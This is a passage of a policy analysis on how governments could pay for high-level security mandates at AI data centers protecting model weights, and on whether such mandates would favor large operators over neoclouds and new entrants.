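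A government can also spread the cost over customers instead of taxpayers. US electric utilities already recover security costs this way. The utility pays for a wall or a control system, asks its regulator to approve the expense, and adds it to customers' bills along with a return on its investment. After a rifle attack damaged a California substation in 2013, its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, planned to spend $100 million over three years on substation security. That is about $18 for each of its roughly 5.5 million electricity accounts, before the utility's return.

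The utility bears the cost until the regulator approves new rates, and it may never recover spending that the regulator considers wasteful. In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Order No. 893 encouraged voluntary cybersecurity spending by letting utilities treat some of these expenses as an investment, recover them over up to five years, and earn a return on the balance. The order generally excludes measures that the law already requires, which limits payment for spending that would happen anyway.

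This method depends on customers who have no other supplier. An AI developer's customers can switch to a rival, so no regulator could promise that the developer would recover $200 million from them. Utilities also earn more when they invest more, so they have reason to prefer expensive equipment to cheaper procedures. If an AI regulator guaranteed a return on shielding, operators would have little reason to find out whether shielded racks could replace a shielded room.

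Governments could adapt the way the US funds airport security, which works with competing companies. Airlines add the September 11 Security Fee to tickets for flights from US airports and pass the money to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens the passengers. Congress set the fee at $5.60 per one-way trip in 2014. It raises more than $4 billion a year, less than half of what the TSA spends, and taxpayers cover most of the rest.

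A 2013 budget law diverted part of the fee from security to reducing the federal deficit, starting at $390 million in 2014 and rising to $1.6 billion by 2025. Revenue also falls when fewer people fly, as it did in 2020, even though the checkpoints still need staff.

Congress once also charged airlines directly, with a fee based on what they had spent on screening in 2000. The industry had told Congress that it spent about $1 billion a year, but once the fee depended on the figure, airlines reported about $319 million. GAO later estimated that they had spent about $448 million. To keep AI companies from doing the same with their planned security spending, a government should collect those figures before announcing how it will use them, or have an outside auditor check them.

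The AI equivalent of the airline fee would be a charge for each hour that a customer uses a chip. By Bernstein's figures, a 1 GW facility has about 425,000 chips. If customers use the chips 70% of the time, a fee of 18 cents per chip-hour would raise the $470 million a year that hardening the building costs. The fee would add less than 2% to a $10 hourly rental price. If every operator paid it and only a tenth of the country's capacity needed hardening, the fee could be about 2 cents. Companies with no SL5 facilities would object to paying to harden their rivals' buildings. Developers that use their own chips would also have to pay, or the fee would not cover much of the training and research it was meant to protect.

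### Higher prices in government contracts

When a government buys secure AI services, the company pays for the security first and recovers the money through the contract price. The government pays after a contract award and a security assessment, and it receives a service it can use for sensitive work.

The Defense Department is about to set rules of this kind. *CMMC For AI?* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that section 1513 of the defense policy law for fiscal 2026 orders the department to write a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The framework covers model weights and will apply the strictest rules to highly capable systems. The department must then add it to its contracts and its contractor certification program. Lawfare, a national security law publication, also reports that the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts.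 Neither account mentions separate funding for compliance.

How much of the security premium a government contract covers depends on how much capacity the government rents. A $200 million premium comes to about $26 million a year over the building's life, and a 100 MW facility costs about $850 million a year to own and run. Suppose federal agencies rent a tenth of the facility for $85 million a year. If they pay only their proportional share of the premium, their price rises by 3% and the company has to find the other $23.4 million a year elsewhere. If they cover the whole premium, their price rises by 31%.

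A contract can also end before the company recovers the cost of its building. A five-year contract at $26 million a year would bring in $130 million, but the company would then have an expensive building and no guarantee of another customer who needs that level of security. A longer contract solves this but commits the agency to one supplier while the technology changes quickly. If a mandate relied on contract prices alone, companies that sell little to the government would therefore bear much of the cost.

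### Publicly funded research

By funding research, governments can reduce the premium instead of just sharing it. The government pays a laboratory or company to develop a technology, and data center operators buy the finished product. If $500 million of research made hardening 10% cheaper, it would save $360 million per GW at the middle estimate and pay for itself after 1.4 GW.

IAPS recommends that the Defense Department create two new program manager positions at DARPA, its advanced research agency, for AI hardware security and physical supply chain security. The work would include protecting chips from side-channel attacks, in which a thief infers secrets from power use or other emissions. IAPS suggests three other ways to pay for research:

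- **Other Transaction agreements** let an agency fund prototypes without many of the usual procurement rules, which is faster but gives the public fewer safeguards on price.
- **Small Business Innovation Research grants** pay small companies in stages, though a small company may struggle to get its design into a major manufacturer's chips.
- **Challenge prizes** pay only for success, so entrants carry the cost of failure and need their own money to begin.

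Nevo wants projects to continue at least until the technology works in a realistic setting, because many promising laboratory results never become products. He also suggests that the government license some of its own methods for resisting tampering and hiding emissions. That would cost little money, but rivals could study the methods once they were in commercial hardware.

ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* asks Congress to fund DARPA grants that would make secure equipment more affordable. None of these proposals comes with a budget. Research grants have a good chance of funding work that companies wouldn't do themselves, because their competitors would also benefit from the results. The funding would fail if nobody bought the finished technology, but a mandate would guarantee demand.

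### Testing, vetting and threat intelligence

Agencies can also provide help that companies can't buy. The agency pays for this help from its own budget and starts providing it when a developer reaches a set level of AI capability or asks to join. In return, the government learns where the country's most important AI systems are weak.

Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA test these systems every quarter by attacking them. They would use break-ins, deception and software flaws unknown outside the agencies, and would check what an employee with valid credentials could steal. Serious problems would have to be fixed quickly, presumably at the company's expense.

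As a rough illustration, if each developer needed a full-time team of 25 testers who each cost $300,000 a year, the government would pay $7.5 million a year per developer. Teams for ten developers would cost $75 million a year, about a sixth of the yearly cost of hardening one 1 GW building. Finding 250 qualified testers who could be spared from other missions might be harder than paying for them.

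Government vetting would save a developer even less money, but it would draw on intelligence records that companies can't search. Sharing threat intelligence would also save little but give developers information they lack, and Nevo proposes faster clearances for key staff so that agencies could share it. Companies may hesitate to take part if they think a tester's report will reach a regulator, and agencies may withhold their best information to protect its source.

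The United States also has no federal agency responsible for analyzing new risks to data centers and leading the response to an attack, according to the American Security Project. The 2026 defense law gives the NSA's AI Security Center a role in AI security, according to Lawfare, but that role is narrower. In May, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia introduced a bill that would require a national strategy for defending data centers. It had made no further progress when Congress.wiki recorded it (*To require a strategy for the defense of data centers*, 2026).

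### Cheaper power and faster permits

Thiergart suggested in her 2025 talk that governments could offer cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level. An operator would pay for the security and receive the benefit after an assessor certified the site.

A power discount would have to be large. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, doubling the price of electricity reduces the value of a 100 MW facility by $441 million. If lowering the price raises the value proportionally, the price would have to fall by about 45% to offset a $200 million security premium. If the utility recovers the discount from other customers, households near the data center will pay for its security. A discount also gives the most money to the operators that use the most electricity, regardless of what they spent on security.

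Faster permits could be worth as much to the operator as a subsidy and cost the public far less. By the Carnegie figures, opening a 100 MW facility about three and a half months earlier would make up for the whole $200 million cost of security. Where operators wait longer for electricity than for permits, priority for a grid connection would be worth more than an early permit. But speeding up permits by skipping a safety or environmental review would shift some of the cost to neighbors.

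An operator needs its permit before construction but can't prove the site is secure until afterwards, so a company could take the fast permit and then leave out the shielding. To discourage this, a government could ask for a deposit of, say, $200 million and return it when the site passes its assessment.

Companies will also turn down a government benefit if its conditions cost them more than it is worth. An amendment in an early version of the House defense bill for fiscal 2027 would have stopped the Defense Department from leasing land for data centers unless the company agreed not to use equipment with components made in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In Federal News Network's *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (2026), an Army official warned that this would discourage companies from building on military land. The official preferred incentives for building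 on secure sites. Most private operators can find other land easily enough that they would refuse a lease with a very expensive condition.

### Government-owned facilities

Nevo's plan gives the government the largest share of the cost and the most control. It has three stages:

1. **Feasibility study.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, would work with the Defense and Energy departments. Besides construction requirements and possible retrofits, they would examine what legal powers the project needs and how to run the facilities.
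2. **Small pilots.** The Defense or Energy Department would fund or build these inference-only sites to test equipment, train staff and handle sensitive work for government customers. The sites could also serve as emergency shelter for a model that turned out, after training, to need stronger protection.
3. **Full-scale facilities.** The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence.

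At the middle estimate, a 10 MW pilot would cost about $420 million to build and equip, or about 1% of the cost of a 1 GW facility. The actual cost would probably be higher, because all the design costs would fall on one small site, but the government could stop after the pilot if the results were poor.

The government would pay more than $40 billion for a full-scale 1 GW facility before any company used it. If developers rented all of it at the price of ordinary computing, the hardened building would cost taxpayers only about $470 million a year. If half the capacity stayed empty, they could lose more than $4 billion a year. Developers may not want their weights in a government building, and the chips would age while agencies negotiated contracts. The government could protect itself by signing up tenants before it ordered chips.

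Congress has considered something close to the first two stages. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, proposed a Defense Department program to build prototypes of highly secure AI data centers and test whether they could resist attacks by foreign states (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment, written for the fiscal 2027 defense bill, includes secure clusters that only run models. It also calls for cost estimates for new construction and retrofits, with a report due within a year of enactment. A public version of those estimates would fill the largest gap in the evidence on what SL5 costs.

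The amendment doesn't specify an amount, and it is unclear whether the House adopted it. The House passed its bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), but it still has to agree on a final text with the Senate. Even then, a defense policy bill generally authorizes spending without providing the money, which requires a separate appropriation.

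The Defense Department has larger plans. DefenseScoop reports that the department's proposed $29.5 billion AI Arsenal initiative for fiscal 2027 would expand its highly secure data centers and pay for government-owned AI infrastructure. At the middle cost estimate, that sum would buy about 0.7 GW of hardened capacity if all of it went to data centers. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", enough for about 0.1 GW. The two figures may overlap, and neither source gives a RAND security level for the planned facilities.

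The $4.2 billion depends entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. The House's defense policy bill left out the $350 billion in defense spending that the administration wanted to fund that way, and MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* found it unclear whether Congress would approve the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that priorities such as munitions and missile defense need steady yearly increases, not only one-time funding. A government that plans to own AI data centers would need steady increases too, because a large facility needs new chips every few years. One-time money would better suit a pilot.

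### Which instruments cost the public least

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the examples above. "Waste" means public money spent on security that companies would have bought anyway, or on capacity that nobody uses.

| Instrument | Speed | Public cost | Risk of waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Slow if Congress underestimates the cost | High, but Congress can cap it | High at SL3, low for measures found only at SL5 |
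| Tax credit | Fast once it is law | High and open-ended without a cap | High, because every eligible company can claim |
| Charge on users | Medium, since it needs a law and a collection system | Low for taxpayers | Medium |
| Contract prices | Slow, because payment is spread over years | Depends on how much agencies buy | Low if the standard exceeds normal practice |
| Research | Slowest to improve real facilities | Low compared with construction | Low, if companies adopt the results |
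| Testing, vetting and intelligence | Fast if agencies have the staff | Low | Low |
| Cheaper power | Fast once a site is running | High, for taxpayers or other customers | High |
| Faster permits | Fast | Low in cash, but neighbors may lose protections | Low |
| Government-owned facilities | Slow | Highest | Low for a pilot, high if large sites stay empty |

Testing, faster permits and a pilot look like the best places to start, because none of them requires an accurate price for SL5. A large grant program does, and starting one before a pilot has measured the cost would repeat Congress's mistake with telecom equipment. A 50% grant for hardening 10 GW of data centers would cost $6 billion if the work added 10% to the cost of the buildings, and $36 billion if it added 60%.

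## Whether mandates favor the largest operators

A mandate would probably favor large operators, though by less than people usually argue. Most of the cost of SL5 grows with the size of the facility, so a small operator would pay only somewhat more, proportionally, than a large one. Expensive borrowing and slow approvals could hurt small operators more than the security program itself would.

### The fixed-cost argument

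Some security costs are the same however large the facility is, so they take a bigger share of a small facility's budget:

increase in capital cost = fixed cost ÷ (size in MW × cost per MW)

Suppose a mandate requires a $200 million security program at every facility, and facilities cost $40 billion per GW, or $40 million per MW.

| Size of facility | Cost without the program | Increase from the program |
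|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| 500 MW | $20 billion | 1% |
| 100 MW | $4 billion | 5% |
| 50 MW | $2 billion | 10% |

The owner of the 50 MW facility can't raise its prices by 10% if customers can rent the same chips from a competitor whose costs rose by 0.5%. It has to accept a lower profit or leave the market. Mitch and colleagues warn that rigid rules may favor large firms, keep smaller ones out and weaken competition.

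The smallest sites in the table matter less if the mandate covers only frontier compute facilities, since few of those would be as small as 50 MW. At 300 MW, the program adds 1.7%.

### Which costs are really fixed

Few SL5 costs are fixed in this way. Some depend on the number of companies or sites, and the largest depend on computing capacity.

| Cost | What it mainly depends on | Who has an advantage |
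|---|---|---|
| Security managers, vetting office, screening software, custom chip features | Number of companies | Companies with many sites |
| Guards, alarm station, accreditation | Number of sites | Companies with large sites |
| Enclosure, shielding, power conditioning, computing lost to encryption | Size of the facility | Large sites, but only slightly |

The next table combines the $200 million program with the earlier estimates for a hardened building ($470 million a year per GW) and a heavy guard force ($15 million a year). It spreads the program's cost over ten years, ignoring interest. It also assumes that small sites need as many guards as large ones, which probably overstates costs for small sites.

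| Yearly cost | 1 GW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened building | $470 million | $47 million | $23.5 million |
| Guards | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Security program | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Total | $505 million | $82 million | $58.5 million |
| Share of the cost of owning and running the facility | 5.9% | 9.6% | 13.8% |

The 100 MW operator pays a share about 1.6 times as large as the 1 GW operator's, compared with ten times as large for the program alone. If encryption also reduced output by 12% at both sites, the shares would be 21.6% and 17.9%, and the ratio would fall to 1.2.

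An SL3 mandate would cost far less, but smaller facilities would bear more of the cost relative to their size. It requires no shielding, so most of the cost would be staff, software and audits. Spread over ten years, the same $50 million program would make up 0.6% of the yearly cost of a 100 MW facility and 0.06% of that of a 1 GW facility. Even 0.6% is unlikely to drive an operator out of business.

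Chip design could be a much bigger problem for small operators. Suppose a buyer has to pay $100 million to have a security feature added to its chips. By Bernstein's figures, a hyperscaler equipping 10 GW would buy about 4.25 million chips, so the feature would cost $24 per chip. An operator equipping 100 MW would pay about $2,350 per chip, or 5% of each chip's roughly $47,000 share of the rack cost. The disadvantage mostly disappears if the chip maker builds the feature into every chip it sells. A government that wants small operators to survive a mandate therefore has good reason to press chip makers to make such features standard.

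### What hyperscalers already have

Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for classified US government work, so they already have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience with accreditation. This lowers their security premium. They would still have to build and hire for a new gigawatt campus, but a neocloud would also have to learn how to get a site approved. If that delayed a 100 MW facility by three months, the loss would be $178 million under the Carnegie Endowment's model, almost as much as the $200 million program itself.

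Hyperscalers also have more influence over chip makers, because a manufacturer is more likely to add security features for a customer that buys millions of chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so they can add features to those chips themselves.

The largest operators can also borrow more cheaply. Hardening the building of a 100 MW facility costs $360 million at the middle estimate. If a hyperscaler can borrow at 5% and a neocloud at 10%, the neocloud pays $18 million a year more in interest for the same work. But it already pays $190 million a year more on the $3.8 billion that the rest of the facility costs, so the mandate makes its existing disadvantage about a tenth larger.

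### How secure neoclouds are now

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, spent April to July 2026 testing security at companies that rent out AI chips. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes extensive tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers. The testers compared software versions with published minimums, looked for settings that exposed one customer to another, and sometimes built a working attack to demonstrate a flaw. They also interviewed providers and their customers.

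Many of the problems the testers found were basic. One provider's software was more than two years out of date, and the testers ran code there in a second customer account, which they also controlled. Another provider's monitoring system let them read operating data from every customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. Only a handful of providers automatically tracked security bulletins, and most of the others updated their software once a month or less.

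Size didn't guarantee good practice. Microsoft's Azure passed several checks, but one of its Nvidia drivers was below the minimum version. Even so, Azure passed all four checks in a comparison where an unnamed lower-rated provider failed them all.

These tests are better evidence of carelessness than of how neoclouds compare with hyperscalers. Nanos and colleagues leave most providers unnamed, and their examples don't provide a failure rate for either group. They looked only for publicly known flaws, mostly from a customer's position, so the results provide little evidence about guards, vetting or resistance to a capable state. SemiAnalysis also sells research and rates cloud providers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the differences between them.

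Some of the flaws would matter less at a frontier compute facility because they arise when customers share machines or networks. Frontier AI developers generally rent whole machines and tightly restrict what the neocloud's staff can do. Renting whole machines still leaves some risk, because some network cards contain a small computer, and tampering with it can survive when the provider wipes the machine for its next customer.

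The findings suggest that many neoclouds would face a higher premium than hyperscalers under an SL3 mandate, because they have more left to do. Much of the work is inexpensive. The provider with the outdated software fixed its problems mainly by upgrading one program and following the vendor's recommendations. But many neoclouds seem to lack the staff and routine to keep doing this, and these are a fixed cost. For SL5, neoclouds start closer to hyperscalers, because even the best frontier AI organizations fall short of that level.

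### What happened to small defense contractors

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) shows what can happen when small companies have to meet the same security rules as large ones. Level 1 requires basic protections, Level 2 applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, and Level 3 applies to high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers.

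Official estimates of the cost vary widely. DefenseScoop reports the department's figures for Level 1, and CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* gives its figure for an outside assessment at Level 2. The law firm PilieroMazza quotes much higher estimates from the Small Business Administration.

| What the company has to do | Estimated cost | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
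| Level 1 self-assessment, larger company | About $4,000 | Defense Department |
| Level 1 self-assessment, small company | Nearly $6,000 | Defense Department |
| Level 2 outside assessment, small company | About $102,000 | Defense Department |
| Certification by self-assessment, small company | About $388,600 | SBA |
| Certification by outside assessment, small company | About $593,800 | SBA |

At Level 1, the department expected small companies to pay more than larger ones in dollars, not just as a share of revenue. At Level 2 with an outside assessment, the SBA's cost estimate is almost six times the department's. The department left out the cost of the security measures themselves because contractors have been required to have them since 2017. CSIS treats the SBA's figure as a total, which would include the cost of fixing weak systems. An AI mandate would lead to the same dispute over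 which security costs to attribute to it.

For a contractor with $2 million in yearly revenue, $102,000 is 5% of revenue and $593,800 is 30%. The higher figure is only 0.03% of the cost of a $2 billion data center. CMMC is therefore good evidence that fixed costs can hurt small companies, but it doesn't show how much they would hurt a company that can afford an AI data center.

The department suspended the next phase of CMMC on July 13, 2026, before outside assessments became widespread, and ordered a 60-day review. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department said compliance was "forcing innovative companies out" of the defense industry. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that some suppliers had told Reuters that high costs and long audit waits were making them reconsider defense work. Neither article gives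 the number of companies that left or shows that larger companies took over their business.

GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the department had already streamlined the program's requirements in 2024 in response to concerns about their complexity. A mandate that small companies find too expensive may not last, even if it improves security.

CSIS describes two ways in which the program favored established contractors:

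- A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an assessment before it can compete. A neocloud looking for its first SL5 customer would be in the same position, with far more money at stake.
- Large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from subcontractors whose work didn't need it, in case they had to share sensitive information later. An AI developer might likewise demand SL5 from every company that rented it chips, including for work that needed only SL3.

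Waiting for an assessor can also favor companies that already have approval. By late 2025, CMMC had only 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, and GAO warned that the department hadn't shown this was enough. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in authorizing new providers under FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, led some agencies to use uncertified services. That evidence concerns waiting times and doesn't compare what authorization costs companies of different sizes. For AI data centers, though, a long wait would probably cost much more than the assessor's fee.

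### Whether overlapping rules cause concentration

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) claims more broadly that overlapping regulations slow data center construction and increase market concentration. The report warns that this creates single points of failure for the whole country. The claim about concentration appears in a summary table, and the body of the report gives no market shares, comparison or source for it.

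Data centers face overlapping rules because they fall under several critical infrastructure sectors, each with its own federal agency, as well as a mix of state laws and industry rules. This overlap plausibly burdens small operators more. If separate audits cost a company $50 million in total, they would add 2.5% to the cost of a $2 billion facility and about 0.1% to the cost of a $40 billion one.

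This argument counts more against duplicate rules than against a mandate. The American Security Project itself wants federal security baselines for data centers, with standards that depend partly on a facility's size. A mandate could help small operators if it replaced several existing audits, but it would make the problem worse if it added another.

### Matching the rules to risk and capacity

Mitch and colleagues recommend making requirements proportional to both the risk a company poses and its capacity to comply. FedRAMP does this by sorting cloud services into low, moderate and high impact levels, with stricter rules where a breach would do more harm. The program for high-risk chemical facilities let companies propose alternative measures that achieved the same result.

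Flexible rules don't always make compliance easier for small companies. Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, small medical providers had trouble completing the risk assessments that more flexible rules require. A security manager whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed found the strict rules for classified contractors easier to follow because they were clear. A standard building design that regulators had already approved might help small data center operators most. It would save them much of the cost of engineering and review without lowering their security.

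A small operator can also carry high risk. The Defense Department wouldn't relax CMMC for small companies because, it explained in the Federal Register (2024), the information is just as valuable when a small contractor holds it, and protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many. The same argument applies to model weights at a 50 MW site.

A threshold based on a facility's size could therefore exempt dangerous models. Mitch and colleagues instead base their example on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model:

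- **Above 10²⁶ operations:** developers must defend against state attackers and undergo regular audits and government attack tests.
- **From 10²³ to 10²⁶:** developers must meet a basic set of standards and undergo yearly audits.
- **Below 10²³:** developers register their models and certify their own compliance with basic standards.

Even a small site can reach the top category. A 50 MW facility would have about 21,000 chips. Assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the facility would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 54 days. A mandate that started at 100 MW would not cover that training run, but the compute threshold would.

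The lower categories could still spare many small developers from the most expensive rules. They would help a neocloud less if it wanted frontier developers as customers, because it would have to protect those developers' models to the highest level regardless of its own size.

### Why a threshold can discourage growth

A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. French labor law, for example, imposes extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of companies just under that size.

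Suppose a mandate starts at 100 MW and an operator has a 99 MW facility. Adding 1 MW means paying for the $200 million program and for hardening the entire building, not just the new part. The operator gains from expanding only if it adds at least this much:

smallest worthwhile expansion = (fixed program + premium per MW × existing size) ÷ (value of each new MW − premium per MW)

The table uses the middle premium of $3.6 million per MW. The last column assumes that hardening the existing building costs three times as much.

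| Value of each new MW to the operator | Smallest worthwhile expansion | With a retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million (Carnegie model) | 6 MW | 13 MW |
| $10 million (a much less profitable market) | 87 MW | 198 MW |

If profits are as high as the Carnegie model assumes, a 100 MW threshold would discourage only very small expansions. In a less profitable market, an operator just below the threshold would have to nearly double its capacity before growth paid off. A neocloud that couldn't raise the money would stay at 99 MW, and larger companies would take the customers it couldn't serve.

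Operators could also avoid the threshold by putting two 99 MW facilities next to each other under different owners. A regulator could prevent this by counting sites together when they share a network or train the same model. Developers could similarly avoid a compute threshold by stopping training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, only 1% below the top category.

Raising security requirements in several small steps would discourage growth less than raising them in one large step. An operator might have to meet SL3 at one threshold, an intermediate level at the next, and SL5 only for the most capable models. Regulators could also give a growing company a fixed period to comply. During that period, however, the company would be holding models that the government considered too dangerous for the lower level of protection.

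### New entrants and shared facilities

New companies have one advantage under a mandate, because they have no old buildings to retrofit. An entrant building a secure 100 MW facility would pay $360 million for hardening and $200 million for the program, or 14% of the facility's $4 billion cost. An established company retrofitting a 1 GW site at three times the normal premium would pay $11 billion including the program, or about 28% of the site's $40 billion cost.

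That advantage for entrants depends on whether the mandate covers existing sites. If it exempts them, established companies can keep running cheaper buildings while every entrant pays for SL5. Even if it covers them, a hyperscaler can move frontier work out of its old sites and train its best models in new ones, which would leave the entrant with little advantage.

Small companies could also share a facility. If four companies with 50 MW each ran separate security programs, each would spend $200 million, or 10% of its capital costs. A single program at a shared 200 MW site would reduce that to $50 million each, or 2.5%. They probably couldn't share everything, since each would want its own vetted staff and controls on its own model weights. If they could share only half of the program, each would pay $125 million, or about 6%.

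Guards, alarm monitoring and the outer fence are the easiest to share. Networks and computing equipment are much riskier to share, as the neocloud tests showed. The safest arrangement would probably be a campus where each company had its own building and red zone. But keeping several developers' weights behind one fence would still make the campus a more attractive target than any of the four separate sites.

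Some commenters on CMMC suggested that it would be cheaper for the Defense Department to provide a shared secure system where contractors could handle sensitive information. The department declined to share the information only through its own platforms, according to the Federal Register. An AI developer would need far more from a government host than a place to read documents, including enough chips to train its models.

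If a hyperscaler owned the shared facility, small AI developers could stay in business by renting secure space from it. Small data center operators would lose those customers, and the developers would depend on a landlord that also trains competing models. A mandate could therefore concentrate ownership of secure data centers even if the number of AI developers stayed the same. Requiring the owner to offer rivals the same prices and access as its own teams would reduce that risk.
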